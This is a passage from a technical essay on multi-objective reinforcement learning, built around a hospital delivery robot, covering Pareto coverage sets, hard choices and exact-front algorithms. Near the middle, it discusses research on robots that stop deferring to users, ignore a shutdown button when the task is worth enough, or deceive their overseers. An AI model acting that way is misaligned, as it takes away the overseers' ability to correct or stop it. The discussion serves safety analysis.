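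The scale for an objective can matter as much as the decision to include it. Suppose the engineers cube the old quiet score and divide by 100. The new scale still runs from 0 to 10 and ranks the five policies in the same order, so the Pareto front keeps the same members. But C now has the value vector (7, 2.16), and with weight w on deliveries it scores 2.16 + 4.84w. It beats A only when w is below 0.42 and B only when w is above 0.53. No weight meets both conditions, so C drops out of the convex coverage set, leaving only A and B. If results varied from night to night, even the Pareto front could change, because averages of cubed scores give extra weight to the quietest nights.

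The cubed scale would be right if the step from 9 to 10 were worth far more to patients than the step from 1 to 2, perhaps because they can sleep only in near-silence. Engineers can't find that out with a sound meter, but they can ask ward staff to compare steps at both ends of the scale. They can also recompute the set on another defensible scale to see which policies are added or dropped.

### Discounting the future

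The discount factor is part of the objective, though it is easy to mistake for a technical setting. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward is enough* that defining a reinforcement learning problem includes choosing what to maximise over time, such as a finite sum of rewards, a discounted sum or an average per step.

Suppose the hospital has two plans for the next two years. Plan X buys soft tyres now and scores 8 for quiet in the first year, then 4 once the tyres have worn. Plan Y waits for quieter motors and scores 5, then 8. Plan X also makes more deliveries in both years. With a yearly discount factor γ, the quiet totals are

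plan X: 8 + 4γ
plan Y: 5 + 8γ

Whoever sets the discount factor γ decides whether the hospital can consider waiting. If γ is below 0.75, plan X is better on both objectives, so the algorithm deletes plan Y, which involves waiting. If γ is above 0.75, both plans are on the front.

Using the same discount factor for every objective is another choice. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the multi-objective problem with a separate factor for each. A shared factor simplifies the mathematics because stationary stochastic policies are then enough to reach every Pareto-optimal value vector. But a hospital could reasonably discount late linen and refuse to discount injuries. Designers can check a factor by working out what it implies in practice. At 0.9 a day, an injury 30 days from now counts for about 4 percent as much as an injury today, which few nurses would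 accept.

### Restricting the utility functions

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) makes the usual assumption that the utility function is unknown but increases with every objective. This is a weak assumption, but it can fail. A robot so quiet that patients don't hear it coming may startle them. The best policy may then be a noisier one that the algorithm has already deleted. The designers should ask, for each objective, whether more would become unwelcome beyond some level.

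Assuming a narrower family of utility functions requires more justification. *Ethics2vec* (2025) bases it on the decisions that a person endorses. The method treats an agent's behaviour as optimal for some weighted sum of the agent's own criteria. If a person endorses the behaviour, the method infers that it is also optimal for some weighted sum of that person's criteria, and calculates which weights are possible. If a hospital endorsed C, for example, its weight on deliveries would have to be between 4/11 and 2/3. The inference assumes a weighted sum, but the designers can test that assumption by including D among the policies they show. If the staff consider the options carefully and still pick D, no weighted sum of deliveries and quiet describes what they want.

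### Policies that score alike

A coverage set needs only one policy for each value vector, so algorithms can delete duplicates, apparently without losing anything. Suppose the engineers find two policies, C and C′, that both make 7 deliveries and score 6 for quiet. C takes the service corridor. C′ takes a short cut through the palliative ward, where its navigation camera films dying patients and their visitors, but a slower lift then cancels out the time saved. Nobody listed privacy as an objective, so every utility function of deliveries and quiet gives the two policies the same score, and the algorithm may keep whichever it finds first. If it keeps C′, the staff see (7, 6) on a screen and have no way to ask for C.

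*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a test problem in which a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Some treasures lie to the left and some to the right, and two policies with almost the same value vector may head in opposite directions. If the waters on the left were hostile and nobody had made avoiding them an objective, the Pareto front would not show which policies went there.

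Their remedy is to record 50 runs of each policy, use a neural network to compress each run into a short list of numbers, and flag pairs of policies that are close in value but far apart in behaviour. They also calculate two measures of how well neighbours on the front match neighbours in behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. Both were about 0.5 for the submarine and close to 1 for a version with the treasures arranged along a smooth curve. A simulated hopping robot with 160 policies scored about 0.95 on both, but the method still flagged two adjacent policies. Videos showed that one lunged forward with large movements while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. A good average can therefore hide pairs that differ greatly. Mone and colleagues stress that their method does not show whether a difference matters to anyone. It also compares only the policies that the learning algorithm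 has returned, so it would not find C if the algorithm had already deleted it.

One branch of optimisation avoids this loss by looking for all the solutions that score alike. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *A Review of Evolutionary Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization*, define two solutions as equivalent when

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ δ

where f gives the list of scores and the decision maker sets the tolerance δ. With δ = 0, the search keeps exact ties such as C and C′. A larger δ also keeps policies that another policy narrowly dominates. They describe two plans for a space mission with scores of (0.462, 1001.7) and (0.463, 1005.3), where lower is better. The first plan dominates the second, but the launches are 440 days apart, so the second is a useful substitute if the first date falls through. *Decomposition in Decision and Objective Space for Multi-Modal Multi-Objective Optimization*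 (2020) gives a reason closer to the hospital's, which is that people may want to compare equivalent solutions on attributes that have no number. The hospital can apply the same idea by turning off the deletion of duplicates and watching a few recorded nights of each policy in a tied group.

### Hard choices that the set does not mark

Even if the hospital gets all of this right, the resulting set does not show which choices are hard, according to the 2026 version of Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. A choice is hard in this sense when its options are incommensurable. The standard test for this is the small-improvement test, as in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist: if someone prefers neither option, and slightly improving one does not settle the choice, the two were not equal. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, would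 presumably have remained torn if he could have done slightly more for the war effort.

Two undominated options may be incommensurable, but one may also be clearly better, or they may be equally good. A policy worth (10, 5.9) doesn't dominate C, at (7, 6), but hardly anyone would give up three deliveries for a tenth of a point of quiet. Wang's example of an obvious winner is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A shopper may be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, though neither basket dominates the other. The dominance test doesn't distinguish these cases. Applying a scalarization afterwards doesn't recover the difference, because no utility function can represent incommensurability. An agent that splits its choices evenly isn't necessarily facing a hard choice, since it may be indifferent or short of information.

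Wang accepts that designers mostly use Pareto methods to remove dominated options before people choose. The argument therefore applies little to a hospital whose staff inspect the set and can notice which comparisons are hard. It applies more to an agent that must choose alone or decide when to ask.

One of the three alignment problems Wang describes for such agents is the blockage problem. Many alignment methods need a set of weights, but according to most pluralist views of ethics no precise set is correct, so these methods cannot proceed. Wang insists that the problem is not about doubt or disagreement, since a panel of experts could be certain and unanimous that several weightings are permissible. The problem arises only if there is no correct weighting to discover, which some philosophers deny. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that there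 is none, and describes keeping a Pareto front as the standard technical response.

The untrustworthiness problem is that people may hesitate to rely on an agent that never finds anything hard, just as they would have wondered about Sartre's student if he had decided without a struggle. This seems the weakest of Wang's points. People have long relied on software that finds nothing hard, and Wang agrees that the difference between people and machines is not a problem in itself.

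The unreliability problem arises when agents learn from people's choices, because a record that somebody chose Lisbon does not show whether that person preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it after much thought. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a related doubt about systems that ask people to compare two outcomes at a time. Researchers usually fit a model that reproduces the answers as closely as possible, but one person's answers may come from several values in irreducible conflict.

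### Testing several permissible weightings

Wang sketches a remedy based on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The agent would contain many reward models, each with its own precise weights representing one permissible way to trade off the objectives. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent prefers it. If they all rate the options equal, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Wang offers this as a conceptual exploration and has not built it.

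In the robot example, suppose the hospital considers any weight on deliveries from 0.4 to 0.6 permissible. C scores between 6.4 and 6.6 over this range and no other policy scores above 6, so C ranks first in every model and no hard choice remains. The models rank A and B differently, but nobody has to settle their order because C beats both. If the permissible weights instead run from 0.5 to 0.8, C is best up to 2/3 and A is best above it, so the hospital faces a hard choice between them.

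This choice passes the small-improvement test, and even large improvements may not settle it. With a perfect quiet score of 10, C would still lose to A by 7.6 to 8 at a weight of 0.8. C would need 8.5 deliveries instead of 7 to score at least as high as A under every model.

The calculation is the same as for a coverage set, except that it considers only the permissible weights. For weights from 0.5 to 0.8, the smallest set that meets the definition is {A, C}. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, it is {C}. The methods for computing coverage sets could therefore also find hard choices, once somebody has said which weights are permissible. As in Pareto dominance, one option beats another only if it does at least as well by every standard, but here each standard is a weighting of both objectives instead of a single objective.

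They would also avoid a mistake that can arise with a small ensemble. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.8 and the agent has only two models, one at each end. If B is best under one model and A under the other, the agent reports a hard choice between A and B and never mentions C, which is best over most of the range.

Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which considers a range of weights because the correct one is unknown. The distinction mainly affects what people do next. The hospital can look for more evidence to narrow the range if there is a correct weight, but if several weights are permissible, no evidence about the weights will help and somebody has to choose.

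A bigger difficulty is that the proposal requires a sharp boundary between permissible and impermissible weights. If the range runs from 0.5 to 0.66, the robot's choice is easy, but if it runs to 0.67, the choice is hard. It is implausible that a difference of 0.01 in a weight could make this difference to anyone's values. Deriving the range from endorsed decisions, as *Ethics2vec* suggests, doesn't solve the problem. If the staff endorse C, the range contains only weights at which C is best, so the choice is automatically easy. The shape of the utility functions also matters, because if every model uses a weighted sum, D can never take part in a hard choice, even if the staff find D very tempting.

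### Chang on commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes hard choices using a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Two options are on a par when they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value overall, yet so different in kind that neither is at least as good as the other. She wants machines that make decisions on people's behalf to recognise such cases and bring a person in.

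In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang explains that someone deciding between law and philosophy, for whom the two careers are on a par, can commit to philosophy. The commitment creates a new reason to be a philosopher, and no machine can make that commitment for them.

If she is right, a hospital may be unable to state its weights in advance. Its staff may have no exchange rate between deliveries and quiet until they commit to a policy, so an earlier questionnaire would have nothing to measure. This is a stronger argument for postponing the choice than that of Roijers and colleagues, who say only that people judge actual alternatives more easily than hypothetical trade-offs. It is also hard to reconcile with their premise that the user already has a scalarization in mind, at least implicitly.

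Chang also thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, people may always toss a coin when they are uncertain or when the options cannot be compared at all. But she thinks they may never do so in a hard choice, where the options are on a par. Wang disagrees, and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona.

Wang has other complaints about how Chang applies her theory to AI. Wang argues that Chang does not specify which systems she means, although a language model can at least describe a choice as hard and a route planner cannot. Chang also assumes that machines should recognise hard choices, though nobody asked this of older software, and calling in a person would defeat the purpose of a system that has to act quickly. She defines hard choices by the reasons people have, but no present AI system responds to reasons. Wang's last complaint is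 that Chang makes no constructive proposal.

Her other work partly answers two of these complaints. When Cherwell suggested that a machine unable to recognise hard choices would go wrong only in those cases, she compared the machine to well-meaning parents. None of their choices need be bad, but a child who follows them all ends up living the life the parents wanted. For a constructive proposal, Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project she leads, using simplified models. In its recruitment example, the system flags a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most, which helps shape the algorithm for later cases. The complaint about reasons seems less serious, because Wang's own ensemble would flag hard choices without responding to any reasons, and presumably a system could flag options on a par in a similar way.

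### Whether one reward number is enough

The argument so far assumes that a list of rewards can do something a single reward cannot. Silver and colleagues propose that maximising one number is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They say this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. In a footnote, they distinguish their proposal, which concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a reward, from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent every goal.

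In 2022, researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning replied that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but not for everything that intelligent agents do. A weighted sum can miss some of the best policies, as it misses D. They also argued that a single number cannot represent some rankings, such as one that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. This is true when outcomes vary continuously, but for a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

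Their practical arguments are stronger. Two are familiar objections to tuning a single reward: new priorities require retraining, and engineers make decisions that belong to others. Another is that people will get rewards wrong at first, so the reply recommends a cycle in which an overseer selects a policy, reviews what it did, and then changes the selection or adds an objective. It concedes that this may fail if the AI system can deceive its overseers.

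The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Once the hospital has chosen its utility function, it can score each policy with one number, and an agent may become very capable by maximising that number. But Silver and colleagues do not say where the weights in a weighted combination should come from. Before the hospital chooses, it ranks C above E but has no ranking of A and C, and no single number can represent that position.

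### Incomplete preferences and safety

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing people to rank everything can make an agent less willing to accept supervision. It studies a game in which a robot wants whatever its user wants but has to learn what that is from the user's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing or defer to the user. If the user is rational, deferring is never worse for the robot. But if the user makes mistakes and the robot is certain about the user's utility, the robot does better by acting without asking.

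Now suppose the user is rational but has two utility functions in mind, and has to pick one option from every pair. On each occasion the user mixes the two functions with a slightly different weight, which averages t and varies less the larger a number s is. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the amounts by which option x beats option y on each function. The chance that the user picks x is then approximately

Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s

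where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a margin of zero into a chance of one half and a large positive margin into near certainty.

Suppose a nurse has two utility functions, deliveries and quiet, with t = 0.6 on deliveries and s = 24, so that τ = 0.1. C makes 3 fewer deliveries than A and scores 6 more for quiet. The average margin is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.9, so the nurse picks C about 75 percent of the time and A the rest. The two functions do not conflict over C and E, and the nurse picks C almost every time. A robot that assumes a single utility function will conclude that the nurse makes mistakes. If it is also certain about that function, it will stop asking.

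Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting the user answer that two options are incomparable. The robot then compares lists of payoffs by dominance, and with a rational user no other action dominates deferring. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because acting at once may also be undominated, and then the theory gives no reason to defer rather than act. The word "requires" in their title is also rather strong, because in their own model a robot that treats the nurse's reversals as mistakes may still defer if it is uncertain enough about what the nurse wants. The benefit of allowing incomplete preferences is that a rational user no longer looks irrational just because some choices are hard.

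They rank the shutdown instruction strictly above the task, because a robot that weighs obeying the off switch against finishing its task will ignore the switch whenever the task is worth enough. Suppose the hospital instead listed obedience to the stop button as a third objective alongside deliveries and quiet. A policy that ignored the button, made ten deliveries and scored 1 for quiet would be undominated, since no other policy makes ten deliveries that quietly. The algorithm would put it in the Pareto coverage set and offer it to the staff as a reasonable choice. To prevent this, the hospital has to give the button priority before it computes the set.

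## Computing the set exactly, and what it costs

Once the hospital has settled its objectives, scales and priorities, an algorithm can compute the set. Outer-loop methods solve a series of single-reward problems and collect the policies they find. Inner-loop methods run once but store a set of value vectors wherever an ordinary algorithm stores one number. On small problems with known transition probabilities, both approaches can give an exact answer. The choice still matters to the staff because some methods cannot return a policy like D, however long they run.

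### Solving one weighting at a time

A designer can solve a single-objective problem at each point on an evenly spaced grid of weights. This produces part of a convex coverage set (CCS), but the designer can't tell from the results whether another policy is better somewhere between two grid points. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes a more selective method, Optimistic Linear Support (OLS), as solving each time for the weights that could improve the current set the most.

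For the hospital robot, OLS first solves at the two extreme weights. A weight of 1 on deliveries gives A, and a weight of 0 gives B. A and B score the same at a weight of 0.5, which is where the pair serves the hospital worst, so OLS solves there next. It finds C, which ties with B at a weight of 0.364 and with A at 0.667. OLS then solves at both new corner weights and finds nothing better.

| Solve | Weight on deliveries | Best score so far | Highest score still possible | Result |
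|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A, scoring 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | B, scoring 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | C, scoring 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 6.36 | 7.45 | nothing better |
| 5 | 0.667 | 6.67 | 7.67 | nothing better |

The "highest score still possible" is the optimistic part of OLS. Each policy's score, plotted against the weight, is a straight line, and the best attainable score at each weight is the highest of these lines. The resulting curve is convex, so between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. After the first two solves, the curve passes through 10 at both ends, so no policy can score more than 10 at a weight of 0.5.

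The same fact proves that after five solves, the set OLS has found contains a best policy for every weight. C reaches the best attainable score at weights 0.364 and 0.667, and its score follows a straight line between them, so no policy can beat C anywhere in that interval. The same argument covers B below 0.364 and A above 0.667. Even if the hospital had stopped after three solves, it would have known that no missing policy could improve on its set by more than about 1.09 points at any weight.

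With two objectives, computing a CCS of N policies takes about 2N − 1 solves, one to find each policy and one to check each corner between neighbours. With more objectives, the lines become planes or hyperplanes, and finding the corners where they meet also takes substantial computation.

D never appears because no weighted sum ranks it first. Trying more weights or using a better solver would not change this. The hospital rules out D by using OLS, before the staff see any options.

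### Searching from targets instead of weights

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), a method by Röpke and colleagues, can find D. It also solves one problem at a time, but each problem starts from a target, called a referent, instead of a list of weights. The solver must return an undominated policy that beats the target on every objective, or report that none exists.

For the robot, IPRO first maximises each objective alone and finds A and B. These give both objectives a range of 0 to 10, so the first target is (0, 0). The solver then measures each policy's gain over the target as a fraction of the largest gain possible on that objective, and looks for the policy whose smaller gain is largest. Before scaling, the smaller gain is 3 for E, 4 for D and 6 for C, so the solver returns C.

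Since nothing dominates C, any other undominated policy must either make fewer than 7 deliveries and score above 6 for quiet, or make more than 7 deliveries and score below 6. IPRO searches the first region by setting a target of (0, 6). Only D beats that target on both objectives, so the solver returns D. Three regions remain, with targets of (0, 7), (4, 6) and (7, 0), and the solver finds no policy in them. After seven solves, IPRO has the whole Pareto coverage set (PCS) of A, B, C and D.

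IPRO also bounds how much it can have missed at each stage, because every undiscovered policy on the front must lie in one of the remaining gaps. After finding C, for example, the best conceivable vectors in the two gaps are (7, 10) and (10, 6). C falls short of the first by 4 points on quiet and of the second by 3 on deliveries. So for any missing policy, the hospital already has one that is at most 4 points worse on either objective. This bound shrinks as the search continues, and IPRO reaches any tolerance above zero after finitely many solves.

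The guarantee assumes a reliable solver. If a learning algorithm fails to find a policy that exists, IPRO wrongly closes a gap. The individual problems are also harder than those in OLS because the smaller of two gains, like the fine for exceeding an annual pollution cap, can't be calculated by adding up a value from each step.

### Carrying sets through the Bellman update

Inner-loop methods change the calculation inside a standard algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with a guess and repeats the Bellman update until the numbers settle:

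Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability T, and the maximum is over the next action a′. With several objectives there may be no maximum, because several continuations can be undominated. The multi-objective update therefore keeps all of them. Q(s, a) becomes a set of value vectors, and the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Prune( ⊕ T(s′ | s, a) ⋃ Q(s′, a′) )

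For each next state, the algorithm pools the vectors of all available actions (⋃). It then forms every combination of one vector per next state and averages the vectors in each combination, weighted by the transition probabilities (⊕). Finally, it prunes the dominated results, multiplies the rest by the discount factor and adds the immediate reward.

Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021), in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that shows one update. An action leads with equal probability to one of two states, with no immediate reward or discounting. From the first state the agent can still collect (10, 0) or (4, 4), and from the second (0, 10) or (4, 4). There are four combinations:

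(10, 0) and (0, 10) average (5, 5)
(10, 0) and (4, 4) average (7, 2)
(4, 4) and (0, 10) average (2, 7)
(4, 4) and (4, 4) average (4, 4)

The algorithm deletes (4, 4), because (5, 5) dominates it, and keeps the other three. D. J. White described this procedure in 1982 and proved that it converges to the correct values for deterministic policies, including those that change with time. The procedure compares averages, so it suits people who apply their utility function to the average outcome.

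Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) uses the same update but keeps only the vectors that are best for some weighted sum. Its sets are therefore smaller, and it returns a CCS, so like OLS it misses D. This is equivalent to running ordinary value iteration for every possible weighting at once.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning (2014) learns undominated vectors from experience, without a model of the environment. For each state and action, it stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors, and adds the average to each vector when it needs the totals. If the robot finds that a corridor is noisier than it first seemed, it can correct one average, and every total that includes the corridor will change. If it stored only totals, it would have to work out which old vector corresponds to which new one. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed the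 method for problems in which an action always has the same result.

All of these methods require a lot of computation when an action can lead to several next states. If an action has four possible next states and each has ten vectors, a single update has to compute 10,000 combinations before it can prune any.

### Following a chosen vector

White's algorithm and Pareto Q-learning return value vectors, so the robot still needs a way to select actions that achieve the vector the staff choose. Suppose they choose (5, 5) in the example above. If the robot picks the continuation closest to (5, 5) in whichever state it reaches, it will pick (4, 4) in both states and average (4, 4), which the algorithm had already deleted as dominated. To achieve (5, 5), it has to pick (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second.

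An agent with fixed weights avoids this difficulty. With equal weights, (10, 0) scores 5 in the first state against 4 for (4, 4), and (0, 10) likewise scores higher in the second. The agent can apply the same weights in every state and reach (5, 5) without remembering anything. But people who pick a vector from a list may not have weights in mind, and no weights would work for a vector like D's.

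The agent therefore has to update its target after every action. If it is following V and takes action a in state s, the future has to supply, on average,

N = (V − R(s, a)) / γ

When only one next state is possible, N is the new target, which is why Van Moffaert and Nowé's agents can follow their vectors easily. When several are possible, the agent has to choose one vector for each state so that their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, is as close as possible to N. It then follows the vector for whichever state it reaches. With |A| actions, up to P vectors for each state and action, and X possible next states, the agent has up to (|A|P)^X combinations to search at every step.

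In the 2021 paper, Roijers and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 2 objectives and 4 possible results of each action. White's algorithm produced 19,208 vectors, or about 1,900 per state, so the agent had roughly 10¹³ combinations to consider at each step. A heuristic search took 5.7 seconds per run of the policy and fell short of the chosen vector by 0.23 on the worse objective. With ten restarts, it took about 15 seconds and matched the vector. A small neural network, trained on records of which next-state vectors the algorithm had combined, took 0.1 seconds and fell short by 0.05. On a second problem, with 20 states and 7 possible results of each action, the network fell short by 0.04 and the searches by 0.32 to 0.40. So even with an exact set, the robot may only approximate what the staff chose.

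The staff could also misread the vector (5, 5), which is an average over many nights. The policy gives (10, 0) on half the nights and (0, 10) on the other half, so someone who picks it expecting a moderate night will never get one. Banning random policies doesn't remove this difference between an average outcome and a single run, because this policy is already deterministic and the chance comes entirely from the environment.

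### Walking along the front

If people accept random policies, the attainable value vectors form a convex shape with flat faces, and each corner is the value of a deterministic policy. Li and colleagues prove that, in a discounted problem that can start in any state, neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. Points on the edge between two corners are the values of policies that blend the two corner policies state by state. These blends trace a straight line if the two policies differ in one state, but almost always trace a curve if they differ in several, and a curve can't be an edge of the shape.

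The algorithm uses this result to walk along the front:

1. Solve one ordinary problem with any positive weights to find a first corner.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in a single state, and discard those that others dominate.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current corner.
4. Keep the faces and edges that touch the corner and are best for some weights that are all positive. A small linear program checks this.
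5. Put any new corners on these faces and edges in a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

With 20 states and 4 actions, each corner has only 60 such neighbours to evaluate. The walk reaches the whole front because, if there is more than one Pareto-optimal corner, each connects to another by an edge on the front.

With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners form the front, but with three, the corners alone don't determine it. Li and colleagues give an example with 4 states and 3 actions in which one corner touches no flat face of the front and connects to the rest only by an edge. A hospital needs to know how the corners connect only if it wants to mix policies rather than run just the corner policies, because mixing the wrong corners gives a dominated result.

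Li and colleagues tested the method on problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives, and it found every face of the true front. Evaluating every deterministic policy instead took time that rose exponentially with the number of actions, and the largest of these problems has about 5.8 million such policies. On problems with 5 or 8 states and four objectives, OLS slowed down much more than their method as the problems grew.

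They attribute the advantage partly to solving an ordinary problem only once, but their own estimates make this less convincing. They estimate that solving one takes about |S|⁴|A| + |S|³|A|² operations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Evaluating one policy on k objectives takes about |S|³k. The method evaluates about |S||A| neighbours at each corner, which takes about |S|⁴|A|k operations, roughly as many as solving an ordinary problem. More of the advantage probably comes from avoiding the search for new weights, which is the part of OLS that becomes slow with more objectives.

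The total work also depends on the number of corners, which grew roughly in proportion to |S|³|A| in random problems with 10 to 50 states, 10 to 20 actions and three objectives. Multiplying this by the work at each corner gives a total that grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling the states means about 128 times as much work. This is much slower than exponential growth but still limits the method to small models. The method also needs exact transition probabilities, and Li and colleagues leave the effect of errors in them to future work.

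"Almost always" means that exceptions have probability zero when the transition probabilities and rewards are drawn at random. But designers don't choose rewards at random, and a rule such as subtracting exactly one point for every step creates many ties, so exceptions may be more common in practice.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* extends the geometry to agents that run indefinitely and care about the long-run average per step. It also gives an exact formula for reaching any point between two neighbouring corners. Suppose two policies differ only at one junction, where the robot spends a fraction ν₁ of its steps under the first policy and ν₂ under the second. To get a share b of the first policy's value and 1 − b of the second's, it should follow the first policy at the junction with probability

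α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

If the first policy brings the robot back to the junction every 10 steps and the second every 5, an equal blend requires choosing the first with probability α = 1/3. A fair coin would give the first policy too much weight, because each choice of it lasts twice as long.

The paper applies these results to a sensor that reports on a moving system over an unreliable radio link. The sensor has to trade the receiver's average error against the number of transmissions. The best policies all transmit once a certain time has passed since the last successful update. Each corner of the front corresponds to one threshold for this time, and its neighbours correspond to the next thresholds up and down. Evaluating one threshold after another therefore gives the whole front without solving any decision problems. In one setting, the same threshold was best for every penalty per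 transmission from 108.7 to 178.1, so a designer trying different penalties in that range would have found the same policy each time.

These fronts leave out D, so walking along them suits a hospital that accepts random policies and cares about average outcomes.

### How many policies there may be

A hospital that wants D considered has to search among deterministic policies. If a policy depends only on the current state, there are |A|^|S| of them, or about 10¹² with 4 actions and 20 states. A computer that evaluated a million policies per second would finish in about 13 days, but with 30 states it would need more than 36,000 years.

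Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, try to find every undominated policy without checking all |A|^|S| policies. They compare policies by their worst-case, average and best-case performance when the transition probabilities are uncertain. They prove that a search can start from any policy and reach every undominated one in at most |S| steps, changing the action in one state at each step and never moving to a policy that the previous one dominates. But the search may have to keep huge numbers of policies that later turn out to be dominated. In the worst case it is no better than checking every policy, and they expect it to require too much computation to be practical. They also propose a faster heuristic, which isn't guaranteed to find every undominated policy.

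The number of undominated value vectors can be much smaller than the number of policies. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, study when this happens. Suppose an agent takes 10 steps and earns a point on one of two objectives at each step. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 different totals, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If each reward instead counts for half as much as the one before, every sequence has a different total, and none dominates another because any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. The front then has 1,024 vectors and doubles with every further step. If the agent never stops, the front is infinite, even though the problem has only one state and two actions.

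Chance has a similar effect. Mandow and colleagues adapted the treasure-hunting submarine problem so that the submarine sometimes drifts the wrong way. In the original version, a grid with six columns has six undominated vectors. With drift, the exact front had 56 vectors with four columns, 3,542 with five and 34,243 with six. With seven columns, the exact algorithm exceeded a 96-hour limit.

Their remedy is to round the vectors before pruning them. Rounding values to the nearest 0.02 shrank the six-column front to 143 vectors that lay very close to the exact ones. It also let the algorithm solve all ten columns, where it found 491 vectors. Coarser rounding sometimes made the front look slightly better than it was, so a rounded vector may have slightly higher values than any policy can achieve. Rounding was less successful on a grid where the agent could move in all four directions and return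 to earlier squares. There, the algorithm solved a five-by-five grid within 12 hours only when it rounded to whole numbers.

Convex coverage sets can also become very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) constructs a family of problems with n states and two objectives whose fronts have n^Ω(log n) corners. The exponent grows with n, so the number of corners eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. If the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm of n, a problem with 1,024 states would have about 10³⁰ corners. The proof starts from road networks where each road has two quantities to minimize, such as time and toll. These networks are known to have this many efficient routes at the corners of their fronts. The proof converts each road's two quantities into probabilities of ending in a red or a blue state, so that each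 of these routes becomes a policy at a corner of the new front.

In the worst case, no algorithm can list all these corners in polynomial time, because there are too many to write down in that time. The random problems of Li and colleagues had far fewer corners, but the worst case shows that restricting utility to weighted sums of two objectives does not guarantee a manageable set.

### Approximate fronts and the number of objectives

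A small loss of precision can make the problem much easier. Etessami and colleagues define an ε-approximate front as a set of attainable vectors in which every attainable vector r has a near match t:

r ≤ (1 + ε)t on every objective

For the robot, C is a near match for D once ε reaches 1/6, because raising C's quiet score of 6 by a sixth gives 7, and C already makes more deliveries. An algorithm with a tolerance of 17 percent could therefore drop D. A hospital whose patients need a quiet score of 7 to sleep would object, so the people who will choose from the set should also help choose ε.

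Etessami and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can compute such a set in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. Their objectives are the probabilities of satisfying requirements, for example that a server eventually answers every request from each of two clients. They turn the problem into linear programs, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had already shown to have small approximate fronts.

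They also give an algorithm that avoids computing the front. Given one value vector, it decides in time polynomial in the size of the model whether some policy achieves that vector and, if so, constructs the policy. If the hospital's problem were in this form, the staff could ask for at least 4 deliveries and a quiet score of 7.5, and learn that mixing B and C would provide both. This suits people who know what they need, but it doesn't show them options they haven't thought of. The policies may need randomness and memory, so neither result helps a hospital that insists on deterministic policies.

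*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) proves a similar result for long-run average rewards. The method can also guarantee that a minimum share of individual runs go well. For example, a download service might maximise its expected profit while keeping its premium connections at 10 megabits per second on average and at least 95 percent of them above 5. This partly addresses the worry that averages conceal bad nights. Approximating the front again takes time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives.

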